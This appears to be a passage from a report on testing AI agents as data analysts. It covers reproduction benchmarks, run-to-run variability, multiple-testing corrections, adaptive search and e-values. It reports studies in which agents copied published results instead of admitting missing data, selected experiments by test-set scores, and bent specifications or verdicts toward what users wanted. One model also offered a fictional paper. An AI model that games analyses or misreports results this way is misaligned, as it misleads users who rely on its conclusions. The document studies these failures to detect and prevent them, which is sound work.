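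*StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of statistical knowledge with 404 questions on 18 topics. Of these, 198 come with a dataset and require the model to pick from 35 statistical functions. The testers produced the correct answers to these by running the right function with the right settings. GPT-5.1 scored 68.6 percent overall, and every model did worse on the questions with data than on the textbook ones. Zhu and colleagues also examined 38 questions that DeepSeek-V3 got wrong and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-72B, got right. About three quarters of these failures were statistical, such as running an outlier detector when the task needed a test of equal spread. The rest were technical, such as passing a setting in the wrong format.

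These scores probably understate what the models can do. The testers rewrote any question that Qwen2.5-72B and a Llama model had answered correctly, in case it had been memorised, and then kept mainly those that at least one of the two now got wrong. This selection makes the questions harder than a typical set, especially for Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 60.6 percent. StatABench also has a language model grade 30 open-ended modelling projects that have no single correct answer.

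### Rerunning published studies

The easiest kind of reproduction gives the agent both the data and the original code. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, built 221 tasks from 54 papers. Each task asks for something like a coefficient or a fact about a chart. They ran every paper's code three times by hand and kept only results that were the same each time. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*, describes a coefficient they dropped because the three runs gave 0.43, 0.40 and 0.41.

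Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, answered 93.4 percent of the tasks correctly and got every task right for 78.0 percent of the papers. The figures for OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, were 62.1 and 35.8 percent. Codex often failed to get the code running because packages were missing or file paths existed only on the original researcher's computer. About a quarter of the answers it did produce were wrong.

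Ten of the tasks are impossible because the archive lacks the data they need, and the correct answer is "No Data". One archive, for example, has a study's German survey sample but not its American one. Both agents got all ten right in all three runs. When Alizadeh and colleagues added the published paper to the folder, overall accuracy rose slightly, but Claude Code's accuracy on the impossible tasks fell to 63.3 percent and Codex's to 90 percent. The agents tended to copy the number from the paper instead of reporting that they couldn't compute it. Ten tasks are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, but a tester should keep the expected results away from the agent.

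*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could reproduce published results without the original code. A language model extracted a description of the methods from each of 48 papers in economics and political science, leaving out all the results. The agent received this description, the data and blank copies of the paper's tables, and had to write code to fill them in. Depending on the agent, 75 to 91 percent of the coefficients it produced had the same sign as the original. Always guessing "positive" would have scored 68 percent. The best agent, GPT-5.4 running in the open-source coding tool OpenCode, produced more than 80 percent of its coefficients within 1.96 standard errors of the original. It left about 14 percent of coefficients blank, so if blanks count as failures, its agreement on sign drops from 91 to about 78 percent.

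Agreement within 1.96 standard errors is a lenient standard because it allows for differences between samples, whereas the agent has the same sample as the original researchers and should get the same number. In the tutoring trial, where the estimate was 3 points with a standard error of 1.41, any answer from 0.2 to 5.8 would pass. By a stricter standard, a little over 40 percent of the coefficients that the strongest agents produced matched the original values almost exactly.

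Many of the differences arose because papers left out necessary details. One paper didn't explain how its data recorded political party. Claude Code treated 100 as the code for Democrat, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode used 200, which was correct. A language model traced the causes of such differences and most often attributed them to the papers. People checked 49 of its explanations, confirmed 33, and were unsure about 10.

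### Why a high reproduction score says little about judgement

When an agent reproduces a paper with its code, the code already contains the specification. Without the code, the agent can still get most of the choices from the methods description, and many of the rest from the row and column labels of a blank table. The benchmarks also include only papers whose results had already been reproduced. So Claude Code's 93.4 percent shows that it can run and repair other people's code, but not that it would have chosen a sound analysis or noticed that the original was unsound.

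Agents can also score higher because they remember papers from their training data. Alizadeh and colleagues tested both agents on 28 social-science papers from an older benchmark, CORE-Bench, which leaves titles and authors visible. Both scored 100 percent. When the researchers removed the identifying details, Claude Code fell to 88.9 percent and Codex to 76.5 percent. Claude Code could fully identify only 11 percent of the papers in the researchers' own anonymised set, and neither agent did worse on those published after its training data ended. Kohler and colleagues made a similar comparison and also found no significant difference, but they had only five papers on each side of the cutoff.

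Grading mistakes can raise or lower scores. Kohler and colleagues informally checked the coefficients that were furthest off and concluded that most of the discrepancies came from units, such as dollars in the paper and cents in the data. SleuthBench used an older model, GPT-4o-mini, to grade answers that a program couldn't check, and nobody corrected its grades by hand. It also allows numerical answers a 5 percent error, so the range it accepts can depend on the units. If the correct peak is 2 degrees Celsius, the grader accepts 1.9 to 2.1. If the same temperature were given in Fahrenheit, it would accept the equivalent of 1.0 to 3.0 degrees Celsius.

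Grading errors matter most for good agents. Suppose a grader marks 5 percent of correct answers wrong and 5 percent of wrong answers correct. An agent that is right 40 percent of the time scores 41 percent, but one that is right 98 percent of the time scores about 93 percent. Most of the second agent's apparent failures are then grading errors, so the tester should read them before drawing conclusions.

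### Why one run is not a measurement

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different code and a different answer. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) asked OpenAI models university-level data-science questions 100 times each and reported results for 41 questions. On easy questions about preparing data, GPT-4o gave stable results. On hard questions about regression and other predictive models, a single run was about as likely to fail as to give a good answer. The runs date from March to June 2025, and Ni and colleagues don't claim that newer models are as unstable.

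Newer models' results still vary. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, records of government appointments in New Brunswick, Canada. The task was to identify reappointments, calculate their rate for each department and year, and regress that rate on the number of appointments. Cui and Alexander ran each combination of model, prompt style and settings ten times, for a total of 480 runs. The estimated slopes differed in size and sign. Most runs found no significant relationship, as a human analyst had, but a few would have led a reader to conclude there was one.

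The results varied even at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model favour its most probable next word. Most of the variation came from data preparation. For example, scripts sorted tied records differently, so they identified different appointments as a person's first. The models wrote their code in one go and couldn't revise it, so the findings may not carry over fully to agents. But Kohler and colleagues found something similar when they had two agents repeat 20 papers three times. The overall grade for a table was usually stable, but in 25 to 32 percent of comparisons between runs, a coefficient moved by more than 1.96 times the original standard error.

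Repeating a run reveals random errors but not consistent ones, such as the patient-selection mistake in the eye study. An agent can give the same wrong answer ten times, so only comparing its answers with the answer key can show whether they are right.

### An interval for the success rate

If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, its success rate is uncertain for the same reason that a poll of ten people is. The simplest interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small numbers. After 10 successes in 10 runs, it gives a range from 100 to 100 percent. The Wilson interval is better:

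(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval.

| Successes | Runs | 95 percent interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 21 to 100 percent |
| 8 | 10 | 49 to 94 percent |
| 10 | 10 | 72 to 100 percent |
| 80 | 100 | 71 to 87 percent |

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, which is reasonable for repeated runs of one question. In a test with many questions, the runs are not independent, because an agent that fails a question once is likely to fail it again. This is the same problem as with the classrooms in the previous section. Suppose a test has 40 questions with 10 runs each, and the correlation between runs of the same question is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 400 runs carry as much information as 73 independent ones. If the agent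 succeeds 70 percent of the time, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, while treating all the runs as independent would give 4.5. The easiest correct method is to calculate the success rate for each question and treat the 40 rates as the data. Adding questions usually helps more than adding runs.

SleuthBench has only one response per question for each model and set of tools, so small differences in its results mean little. On the business questions, for instance, GPT-5.6 Sol got 61 of 70 right with Python alone and 57 with the precomputed statistics, an order that a second run could easily reverse. The difference between 83.8 and 41.9 percent across all six models is far too large to come from variation between runs.

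### Building a test from an organisation's own data

Tests built from an organisation's private data have an advantage over public benchmarks, because a model is unlikely to have seen the answers. Suppose a retailer wants agents to evaluate its promotions. It can take real sales from 200 shops in a period without promotions, pick 100 shops at random, label them as having had a promotion, and raise their recorded sales by 4 percent. The true effect is then 4 percent, and the data keep their real seasonal patterns, gaps and outliers. To test whether the agent handles confounding, the retailer can assign the invented promotion mostly to shops that were already growing faster. The true effect is still 4 percent, but a simple comparison of sales growth will exaggerate it. The retailer can make new versions of the test whenever it needs them by repeating the random draw.

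Some questions should have no answer, for example because the retailer has deleted the column that records which shops took part. Others should come from past work, in the words employees used, since the SleuthBench results suggest that those are harder for agents. For these, two statisticians should work out the answer separately before any agent sees the question. If they disagree for good reasons, the answer key should accept both answers.

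The agent must not have access to the answer key or the old reports. Kohler and colleagues found in early trials that agents with access to the results often copied them, so in the final version of the study they checked which files each agent opened and whether its script contained results typed in as plain numbers. Graders should convert units before comparing answers, and a person should read a sample of the grades.

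Computing costs are modest. In an earlier version of *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, an average run took 8 to 35 minutes and, for the agents with recorded costs, cost $0.93 to $7.54 per paper. At those prices, running 40 questions five times each would cost roughly $190 to $1,500. The experts' time for preparing the answer key will probably cost more. The organisation should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the software around it. In Kohler and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4's results had the same sign as the original results 91 percent of the time in OpenCode but 75 percent in another tool, mini-SWE-agent.

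## How many analyses were tried before one was reported?

An answer key measures how often an agent is right over many questions. But a reader with one finished analysis cannot tell from the p-value whether the reported result was the only one the agent obtained or the best of thirty.

### How false positives accumulate

Suppose an agent tests k effects, none of which exists. Each valid test at the 0.05 level has a 95 percent chance of finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all k find nothing is 0.95ᵏ, so the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. This chance is 23 percent for 5 tests, 40 percent for 10, 64 percent for 20 and 92 percent for 50.

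Tests on the same dataset are rarely independent. Two regressions that differ in one control variable use the same rows, so an unlucky sample distorts both in the same direction. This lowers the chance of at least one false positive, down to 5 percent in the extreme case where all the tests always give the same result at a 5 percent significance threshold. Twenty tests of effects that don't exist still produce one false positive on average, but the false positives are more likely to occur together.

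Statisticians measure the error of a whole set of tests in two ways. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the set. The false discovery rate is the average share of false positives among the significant results, counted as zero when nothing is significant. The family-wise rate suits a decision that a single false positive would ruin, such as whether to approve a drug. The false discovery rate suits screening, where someone will follow up the findings and can tolerate a few false positives.

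Suppose an agent compares two groups of pupils on five outcomes and gets p-values of 0.003, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30. Without correction, four are significant. The table shows the limit each p-value must meet under three standard corrections.

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| 0.021 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
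| 0.045 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Significant results | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Bonferroni divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With five tests, each has at most a 1 percent chance of a false positive, so the chance of at least one is at most the sum, 5 percent, however the tests are correlated. Holm compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next smallest with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. The limit can rise because, after a correct rejection, at most four non-existent effects remain. Holm controls the chance of at least one false positive (the family-wise error rate) as strictly as Bonferroni and finds every effect that Bonferroni finds, so Bonferroni's only advantage is simplicity.

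The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets a limit for each, equal to 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. It then finds the largest p-value within its limit and declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation.

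Corrections reduce power. The tutoring trial had an 81 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 4 points. If that test is one of 20, Bonferroni reduces the chance to 42 percent. In the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 were true, uncorrected testing produced 80 correct findings and 45 false ones. Benjamini–Hochberg would produce about 39 correct findings and 2 false ones. Bonferroni would produce about 10 correct findings and almost never a false one.

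### When each result shapes the next analysis

All these corrections need a list of tests, and an agent exploring a dataset doesn't have one. It might find no effect of a migraine drug overall, then look at women, see a hint of an effect, and look at women under 40. In another sample the hint might have appeared among older men, and the agent would have looked more closely at them instead. A count of three tests understates the search because it leaves out the tests the agent would have run if the earlier results had been different. Statisticians call choosing analyses based on earlier results adaptive data analysis.

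*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a way to limit the risk of false positives when an agent uses earlier results to choose its next test. Suppose the agent has received ten answers, each either "significant" or "not significant". There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of answers, and each could lead to a different eleventh test. To keep the risk of a false positive at 5% across all of those possible tests, the eleventh test would need a p-value below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. If the agent sees full estimates instead of yes-or-no answers, the number of possible sequences is far larger.

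They also simulated an analyst working with 10,000 columns of random numbers and a random yes-or-no label, so no rule could predict the label more than half the time. She used 10,000 rows for training and another 10,000 as a holdout, meaning data set aside for checking. As a seemingly sensible precaution, she kept only columns that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets. She then combined the 500 strongest into a single prediction, which was more than 63 percent accurate on both the training data and the holdout.

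The holdout failed because the analyst had used it to choose the columns. Each chosen column had a chance correlation with the label of about 0.015 in the holdout, which is negligible alone. But the sum of 500 such columns is a score that lies, on average, 0.34 standard deviations on the correct side, so it predicts the label correctly 63 percent of the time.

### Ten rounds of search with no effect to find

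He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, measured the effects of adaptive search by language models. They used real databases of Formula 1 races, classified advertisements, Amazon book reviews and beer ratings. A virtual coin flip determined whether each driver, advertisement, product or user received an imaginary treatment that changed nothing, so any significant effect was a false positive. Eleven language models, including Qwen3.5-9B and several versions of Google's Gemma 4, each analysed 240 experiments, made up of 60 random assignments for each database.

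Each model had ten rounds to improve the analysis. In each round it wrote a small program that computed facts about each unit's past, such as how many orders a customer had placed in the previous 90 days, and the system adjusted the estimated effect for those facts. In a randomized experiment, this adjustment reduces noise without introducing bias. After each round, the model saw the estimate, confidence interval and p-value that each of its programs so far had produced on the complete data. In the last round it chose which one to report. The prompt also said that a product team believed the treatment worked, which slanted the request towards a positive answer.

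The reported interval excluded zero in 11.1 percent of experiments, compared with a nominal rate of 5 percent. The intervals from the models' first analyses, which they chose before seeing any results, excluded zero in 7.5 percent.

Ten independent tests would have produced at least one false positive 40 percent of the time. The models' ten analyses were far from independent, because they all compared the same treated units with the same untreated ones. If the coin flips happened to put more big spenders in the treated group, every analysis started from that imbalance, and the adjustments removed only part of it. Ten tests whose results correlate at 0.95 with one another produce at least one false positive about 10 percent of the time, close to the rate He and colleagues observed.

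The 11.1 percent is a mild case because the models could change only the adjustment in a randomized experiment. An agent that can also switch outcomes, drop rows or examine subgroups runs tests that are much less correlated. Separate subgroups share no rows, so testing ten of them comes close to the full 40 percent.

He and colleagues' 95 percent interval of 10.0 to 12.4 percent treats all 2,640 runs as independent. It is probably too narrow, since the eleven models seem to have analysed the same random assignments. This overlap could also explain why even the first analyses had a false positive rate above 5 percent, because 18 false positives in 240 experiments is compatible with a true rate of 5 percent. The harm from searching is clearer. Individual models had false positive rates of 9.6 to 12.5 percent when they searched the complete data, and 5.4 to 7.9 percent under a rule that He and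 colleagues call Lock Before Reveal.

Under that rule, the experiment's data arrive in ten batches, and the model must submit its program for each batch before that batch's outcomes become visible. It may then use those outcomes to write the programs for later batches. The final estimate averages the results from all ten batches, each analysed with the program locked for it. The overall false positive rate was 6.8 percent, about the same as with no search. To check that locking the programs in advance made the difference, the researchers reran the locked programs on the complete data and picked the most significant result each time. The false positive rates rose again to between 8.8 and 12.1 percent.

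The rule works because a program fixed in advance cannot respond to chance patterns in the new batch. Treatment is still assigned at random to every unit in that batch, so the program's errors cancel out on average between the two groups. This holds even if the model is searching for a significant result, but only in experiments where the analyst knows each unit's probability of treatment.

### Stories about noise

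The random dataset that Adam Kucharski gave to Claude Code, described earlier, shows the same problem in data with no imposed structure. In the second session, Claude reported several findings besides the gap in leisure activities between women and men. According to *The era of the statisticAIn?*, it reported that more screen time went with fewer steps among people aged 18 to 30 (a correlation of −0.26) but more steps among the over-70s (+0.17), and suggested that screen use in old age may be a sign of general engagement. It also reported that screen time went with more walking among professionals and less among the unemployed, and recommended that health programmes take occupation into account.

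Splitting 100 people into four age groups leaves about 25 per group. If there is no true correlation, a correlation computed from 25 people has a standard error of about 0.2, so both age-group correlations are ordinary chance results. Claude gave no p-values for them and did not say how many other splits it had examined.

The gap between women and men had a p-value of 0.0001. Multiplying by 25 gives 0.0025, so the gap would still be significant after the correction that made the first session's result on education nonsignificant. Yet the first session had supposedly made all the group comparisons on the same data, and its strongest reported result had a p-value of 0.019. The two sessions must have used different tests, or one of them contained a mistake, and correcting for multiple tests can't fix a wrong p-value.

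A more systematic experiment suggests that agents usually recognize noise, but not always. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, took 11 published datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, and shuffled every column separately to destroy all relationships between columns. They ran GPT-5.2-Codex 100 times on shuffled versions of each dataset and asked for an answer from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The average answers ranged from 7 to 32, so the agent mostly leaned towards no, but in some runs it still gave a strong yes. The researchers read those runs and found that the agent had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and based its answer on the lowest p-value.

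Asking an agent how sure it is would not have caught these runs. A second agent read each analysis and estimated how often a repeat would give a more positive answer, but on shuffled data its estimates correlated with the actual frequency at only 0.18.

Shuffling can also correct for a search when nobody has counted the analyses tried. An organisation could shuffle the outcome column of its dataset 99 times and have the agent analyse each copy from scratch. If the agent reports a stronger effect on the real data than on any of the copies, the p-value for the whole procedure is 1/100, however many tests the agent ran. The 99 extra runs would cost about $90 to $750 at the per-run costs that Kohler and colleagues reported. The shuffling has to match how the data arose, so if a trial assigned treatment by classroom, the shuffle must keep each classroom's outcomes together.

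### Counting tests from the trace

The easiest remedy is to count the tests in the trace and correct for that number. The report alone is a poor substitute for the trace. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that conduct machine-learning research without human help. Both chose which experiments to write up partly by their high scores on the final test data, even when those experiments had done badly in training or validation. The researchers had a language model look for this and three other kinds of flaw. It classified 51 percent of cases correctly when given only the finished paper, about as well as a coin flip, and 74 percent when also given the logs and code.

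Even a complete trace records only the tests the agent ran, not the ones it would have run after different results. It also covers only one session. If a user starts ten sessions and keeps the most interesting one, its trace shows a tenth of the search, so an organisation should log tests by dataset. The Bonferroni correction is too strict when the analyses are nearly identical. In the experiment with ten rounds of adjustment, dividing 0.05 by 10 would have discarded real effects to guard against a much smaller increase in false positives than the correction allows for.

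### Holding data back

The agent can instead explore one part of the data freely and test a single hypothesis on the rest. If the tutoring trial kept half its pupils for the final test, the standard error would rise from 1.41 to 2 points, and the chance of detecting a true effect of 4 points would fall from 81 to 52 percent. A Bonferroni correction gives more power than this for up to nine tests. With ten or more, holding back half the pupils gives more power, provided the exploration picks the right hypothesis.

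A holdout like this provides a valid check only once. If the agent sees a result from it and then changes the analysis, the holdout has become part of the search, as in the simulation with 10,000 random columns. The holdout should therefore be stored where the agent cannot open it.

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout, a reusable holdout that limits how much each use reveals. The analyst computes a quantity on the training data, such as a model's accuracy, and submits it. If the holdout gives nearly the same value, Thresholdout returns only the training value, so the analyst learns almost nothing new. If the values differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the holdout value with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, it stops answering. In the simulation with random columns, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting to the holdout.

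The drawback is that the mathematical guarantee needs a lot of data. Suppose an agent asks 100 questions, up to ten of which exceed the threshold. For all the answers to be within 5 percentage points of the truth with 95 percent confidence, the published formula requires about 55 million holdout records. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their simulation and say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use. Anyone who uses looser settings with an agent is relying on simulation results rather than on the theorem.

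### Fixing the analysis first

Preregistration means writing down the hypothesis and the analysis plan before seeing the data. It doesn't reduce statistical power, but it gives little protection when the dataset already exists, because an agent can run fifty analyses in an afternoon and preregister the one with the best result. Software can enforce the order by hiding the outcome column from the agent until it has submitted a time-stamped plan. The agent can still check sample sizes, missing values and odd codes, but it can't adapt the plan to surprises in the outcome. The plan should therefore specify what to do if an assumption fails, as Wu and colleagues recommended after the eye study.

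Lock Before Reveal is more flexible, since the plan can improve from batch to batch, and it uses all the data. He and colleagues compared it with a conventional split, in which the models searched on three of the ten batches and estimated the effect from the other seven. Leaving 30 percent of the data out of the estimate makes a confidence interval about 20 percent wider. The models' adjustments did not fully make up for this, and the intervals were 2 to 7 percent wider than with no adjustment. Under Lock Before Reveal, they were 13 to 17 percent narrower than with no adjustment. These figures come from tests of twelve language models on ten experiments with a known effect.

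### Tests that allow repeated looks

Data often arrive in batches, and an agent monitoring an experiment can recompute the p-value after each one. If there is no real effect, an agent that checks after each of ten equal batches and stops as soon as the p-value is below 0.05 will still report an effect about 19 percent of the time.

E-values avoid this. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if there is no effect. In that case it can reach 20 at most 5 percent of the time, because otherwise its average would exceed 1. Rejecting the hypothesis of no effect when the e-value reaches 20 therefore gives a false positive rate of at most 5 percent.

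*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against the hypothesis of no effect in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Suppose a retailer tries a new layout in one shop of each matched pair. A bettor starts with £1 and, for each pair, stakes a fifth of her money that the shop with the new layout will outsell its partner. A win multiplies her money by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. If the layout makes no difference, she wins half the time and gains nothing on average. If her money ever reaches £20, that is strong evidence for the new layout, and she may stop then.

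This freedom reduces the test's power somewhat. After 100 pairs, the bettor needs 63 wins to have £20. An ordinary one-sided test needs 59, but it is valid only if the retailer decided on 100 pairs in advance and looked at the results only once.

E-values handle repeated looks at the data over time, but a search over many possible signals still needs a correction, as *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) explains. One correction is to average the e-values of all the analyses, which is valid no matter how the analyses are correlated. If nine of ten analyses have e-values near zero, the tenth must reach 200 for the average to reach 20. The analyst still has to choose the ten analyses before seeing the data.

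Guo (2026), in *Evidence-Gated Research*, simulated automated searches that ignore these limits. Each search repeatedly proposed changes to a model and adopted any that passed a test based on e-values. When none of the changes was a real improvement and the searches did not correct for the number of tests, 99.9 percent of them had adopted at least one change by the 500th test.

In another simulation, Guo fixed one candidate before looking at the test data, and it wrongly passed in 0.052 percent of trials. When the search picked the best of 64 variants using the test data and then tested it on the same data, the rate was 3.8 percent, about 73 times as high. That is still below 5 percent because this test is very conservative. When the chosen variant was tested on fresh data, the rate fell to 0.063 percent.

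### Comparisons hidden in text labels

Sometimes the search happens while the data are being created. For example, a researcher can test whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones by having a language model label every sentence and then comparing the parties. Each combination of model and prompt produces different labels and so a different p-value. The code for the final comparison contains only one test, even if the researcher or agent tried thirty combinations.

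Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often the choice of model and prompt could change a study's result. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science and had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts each. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the models' labels and with human ones. Where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference in 94.4 percent of cases. Restricting the choice to the seven best models reduced this to 69.7 percent. Where the human labels did show a difference, some combination reversed its direction in 68.3 percent of cases.

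Much of the problem remains even without a search. With GPT-4o, the best model overall, a single prompt produced a significant difference in 26 percent of the cases where human labels did not. A model can make more mistakes on one group of texts than on the other, and those mistakes can then appear as a difference between the groups. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't help, because there was only one test. The 26 percent includes some trivial disagreements, such as a p-value of 0.06 with human labels and 0.04 with the model's, but errors were also common far from the significance threshold. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may label more accurately.

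Human labels are the most direct remedy. Using 100 of them and ignoring the model's labels cut false positives to about 10 percent. Other methods use a human-labelled sample to estimate and subtract the model's errors. These brought false positives down to the nominal rate but raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points.

Suppose a model labels 30 percent of one party's sentences as economic and 25 percent of the other's. Comparison with human labels on a sample of 100 sentences from each party suggests that the model overcounts by 4 points for the first party and is right on average for the second. Correcting for this reduces the difference between the parties from 5 points to 1. If the model and the humans disagree on a tenth of the sentences, the correction alone adds a margin of error of about 9 points, so even a real difference of 5 points would usually go undetected.

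Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a remedy that needs no human labels. Ordinary preregistration fails here because researchers can try a released model before they preregister. Under the proposal, they preregister the prompt, settings and analysis, along with rules for which future models qualify. They then run the study on the first qualifying model released afterwards, so they can't have tuned the prompt to a model that didn't exist when they preregistered.

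They tested the idea on two questions with known answers: how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI (presumably none), and how often the second of two days in a food diary had fewer calories (half the time). They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models and counted an answer as a false effect if it was at least 3 percentage points too high. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. They also preregistered their own test in March 2026. Seven combinations had produced a false effect on the model before Grok 4.20, and six of them did not produce one on Grok 4.20.

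These success rates of about 73 percent are less impressive than they look, because most of the hacks that the procedure blocked could have been luck. The diary test used only 100 pairs of days, so a model that guessed at random would have a 31 percent chance of choosing the second day at least 53 times and being counted as hacked. If the next model also guessed at random, the same combination would have a 69 percent chance of falling short of 53. A prompt that someone had deliberately tuned over many attempts might carry over more often.

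The procedure adds little delay, however. A researcher who preregistered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited 14.5 days on average for the next qualifying model. The procedure also did not noticeably reduce the chance of detecting real effects in the diary data. It protects only against tuning the labels, so a researcher who has already explored the texts and picked a hypothesis that fits them still needs new texts.

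## Will an agent bend an analysis toward the answer its user wants?

A long search produces false positives even when nobody prefers a particular result. Users often do prefer one and reveal it in their prompts. For example, a manager might ask an agent to show that a promotion worked, or a researcher might mention that a significant result would help a paper. Language models tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. One likely cause is that developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

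An agent could give its user the answer they want by choosing a specification that moves the estimate toward it. It could also leave the estimate alone and draw a conclusion from it that the user would prefer, in which case someone who recomputes the numbers will find nothing wrong.

### Requests that agents refuse and requests they accept

Asher and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents the data from four published political-science studies. Each study used a different research design and found little or no effect. The researchers combined two ways of framing the research with four levels of pressure to find a significant result. The 640 runs averaged ten for each of the 64 combinations of agent, study, framing and pressure.

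Balani and Panda (2026) report in *Reporting Under Pressure* that the agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts. The estimates also stayed stable under prompts that explicitly requested significant results, which the agents refused to supply on the grounds that it would be scientific misconduct. When a prompt presented searching through specifications as a way to report uncertainty, the agents stopped refusing and searched systematically. The estimates then grew most in the designs that left the analyst the most choices.

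A randomized trial gives an agent fewer ways to bend the result than an observational study does. If the tutoring lottery has 100 pupils in each group, the groups' averages on last year's test will typically differ by about 1.4 points by chance. If each extra point on that test predicts half a point on this year's, adjusting for the difference moves the estimated effect by about 0.7 points. That is half a standard error, enough to turn a p-value of 0.10 into 0.03. With 10,000 pupils in each group, the adjustment typically moves the estimate by only 0.07 points.

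If there had been no lottery, and the pupils who signed up for tutoring had scored 6 points lower than the others the year before, adjusting for those earlier scores would move the estimate by 3 points, however many pupils there were. An agent steering toward a particular answer could therefore change the result far more by choosing whether to adjust and which comparison group to use than it could with a lottery. Even in a trial, it can still choose among outcomes and subgroups.

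The request that the agents did not refuse resembles good practice, since careful analysts also run many specifications and report the whole range. Reporting only one end of that range is misuse, but an agent that checks for openly dishonest requests can easily miss it. The agents' results may also have stayed stable under the other prompts partly because the studies were already published, and a model that learned a null result in training may tend to produce estimates close to it.

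Models also differ in whether they refuse openly dishonest requests. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a test with five classes of request, from naive curiosity to deliberate fraud. Semafor's *AI is prepared to commit science fraud research finds* reports that, of the 13 models tested, Anthropic's Claude usually pushed back, while xAI's Grok offered a "completely fictional" paper.

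Pressure can also make an agent give an answer when the data needed for one are missing. This was the case for ten tasks in the reproduction benchmark described earlier. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), a blog post, reports that a confirmatory prompt raised Codex's accuracy on the other tasks from 62.1 to 74.1 percent but lowered its detection of the impossible ones from 90 to 60 percent. The starting figures of 62.1 and 90 percent may come from different conditions, since Codex caught all ten impossible tasks when it could not see the published paper and 90 percent when it could. With so few tasks, the size of the drop is uncertain.

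### When the estimates stay put and the verdict changes

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate experiment and distinguishes two layers of an analysis. In the design layer, the analyst makes choices about measurement, sample, model and robustness checks. In the verdict layer, the analyst turns the resulting estimates into a conclusion, such as "the data support the hypothesis".

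Researchers had two AI agents test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policy, using the same international survey data on which 73 teams of human researchers had already tested it. A negative estimate supports the hypothesis. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each analysed the data 20 times. In each run, the agent wrote a plan, ran its own code and wrote a conclusion, without human help or memory of earlier runs. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a confirmatory prompt, which told the agent to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis.

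| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, confirmatory | Codex, neutral | Codex, confirmatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that concluded "support" | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Estimates significantly negative | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Estimates significantly positive | 3.8% | 4.3% | 15.8% | 5.0% |

Under the confirmatory prompt, Claude Code's estimates changed little, but its verdicts reversed because it based them on different results. Even under the neutral prompt, it fitted an average of 53 models per run and nearly a fifth of its estimates were significantly negative, so a typical run already contained about ten results that seemed to support the hypothesis.

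The Codex result does not rule out a large effect. With 20 runs per prompt, an increase from 3 runs to 5 is compatible with both no change and a rise of about 35 percentage points. Another prompt, which told the agents that they personally believed the hypothesis, had no detectable effect on either agent's average estimate or verdicts.

Claude Code had been told to select supportive results, so its 18 verdicts partly measure obedience. In an earlier draft, *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues warn against reading the verdicts as deliberate deception and mention instruction-following as a possible explanation. The motive makes no difference to someone who receives only the conclusion. The draft also notes that the experiment covers a single research question and two agents.

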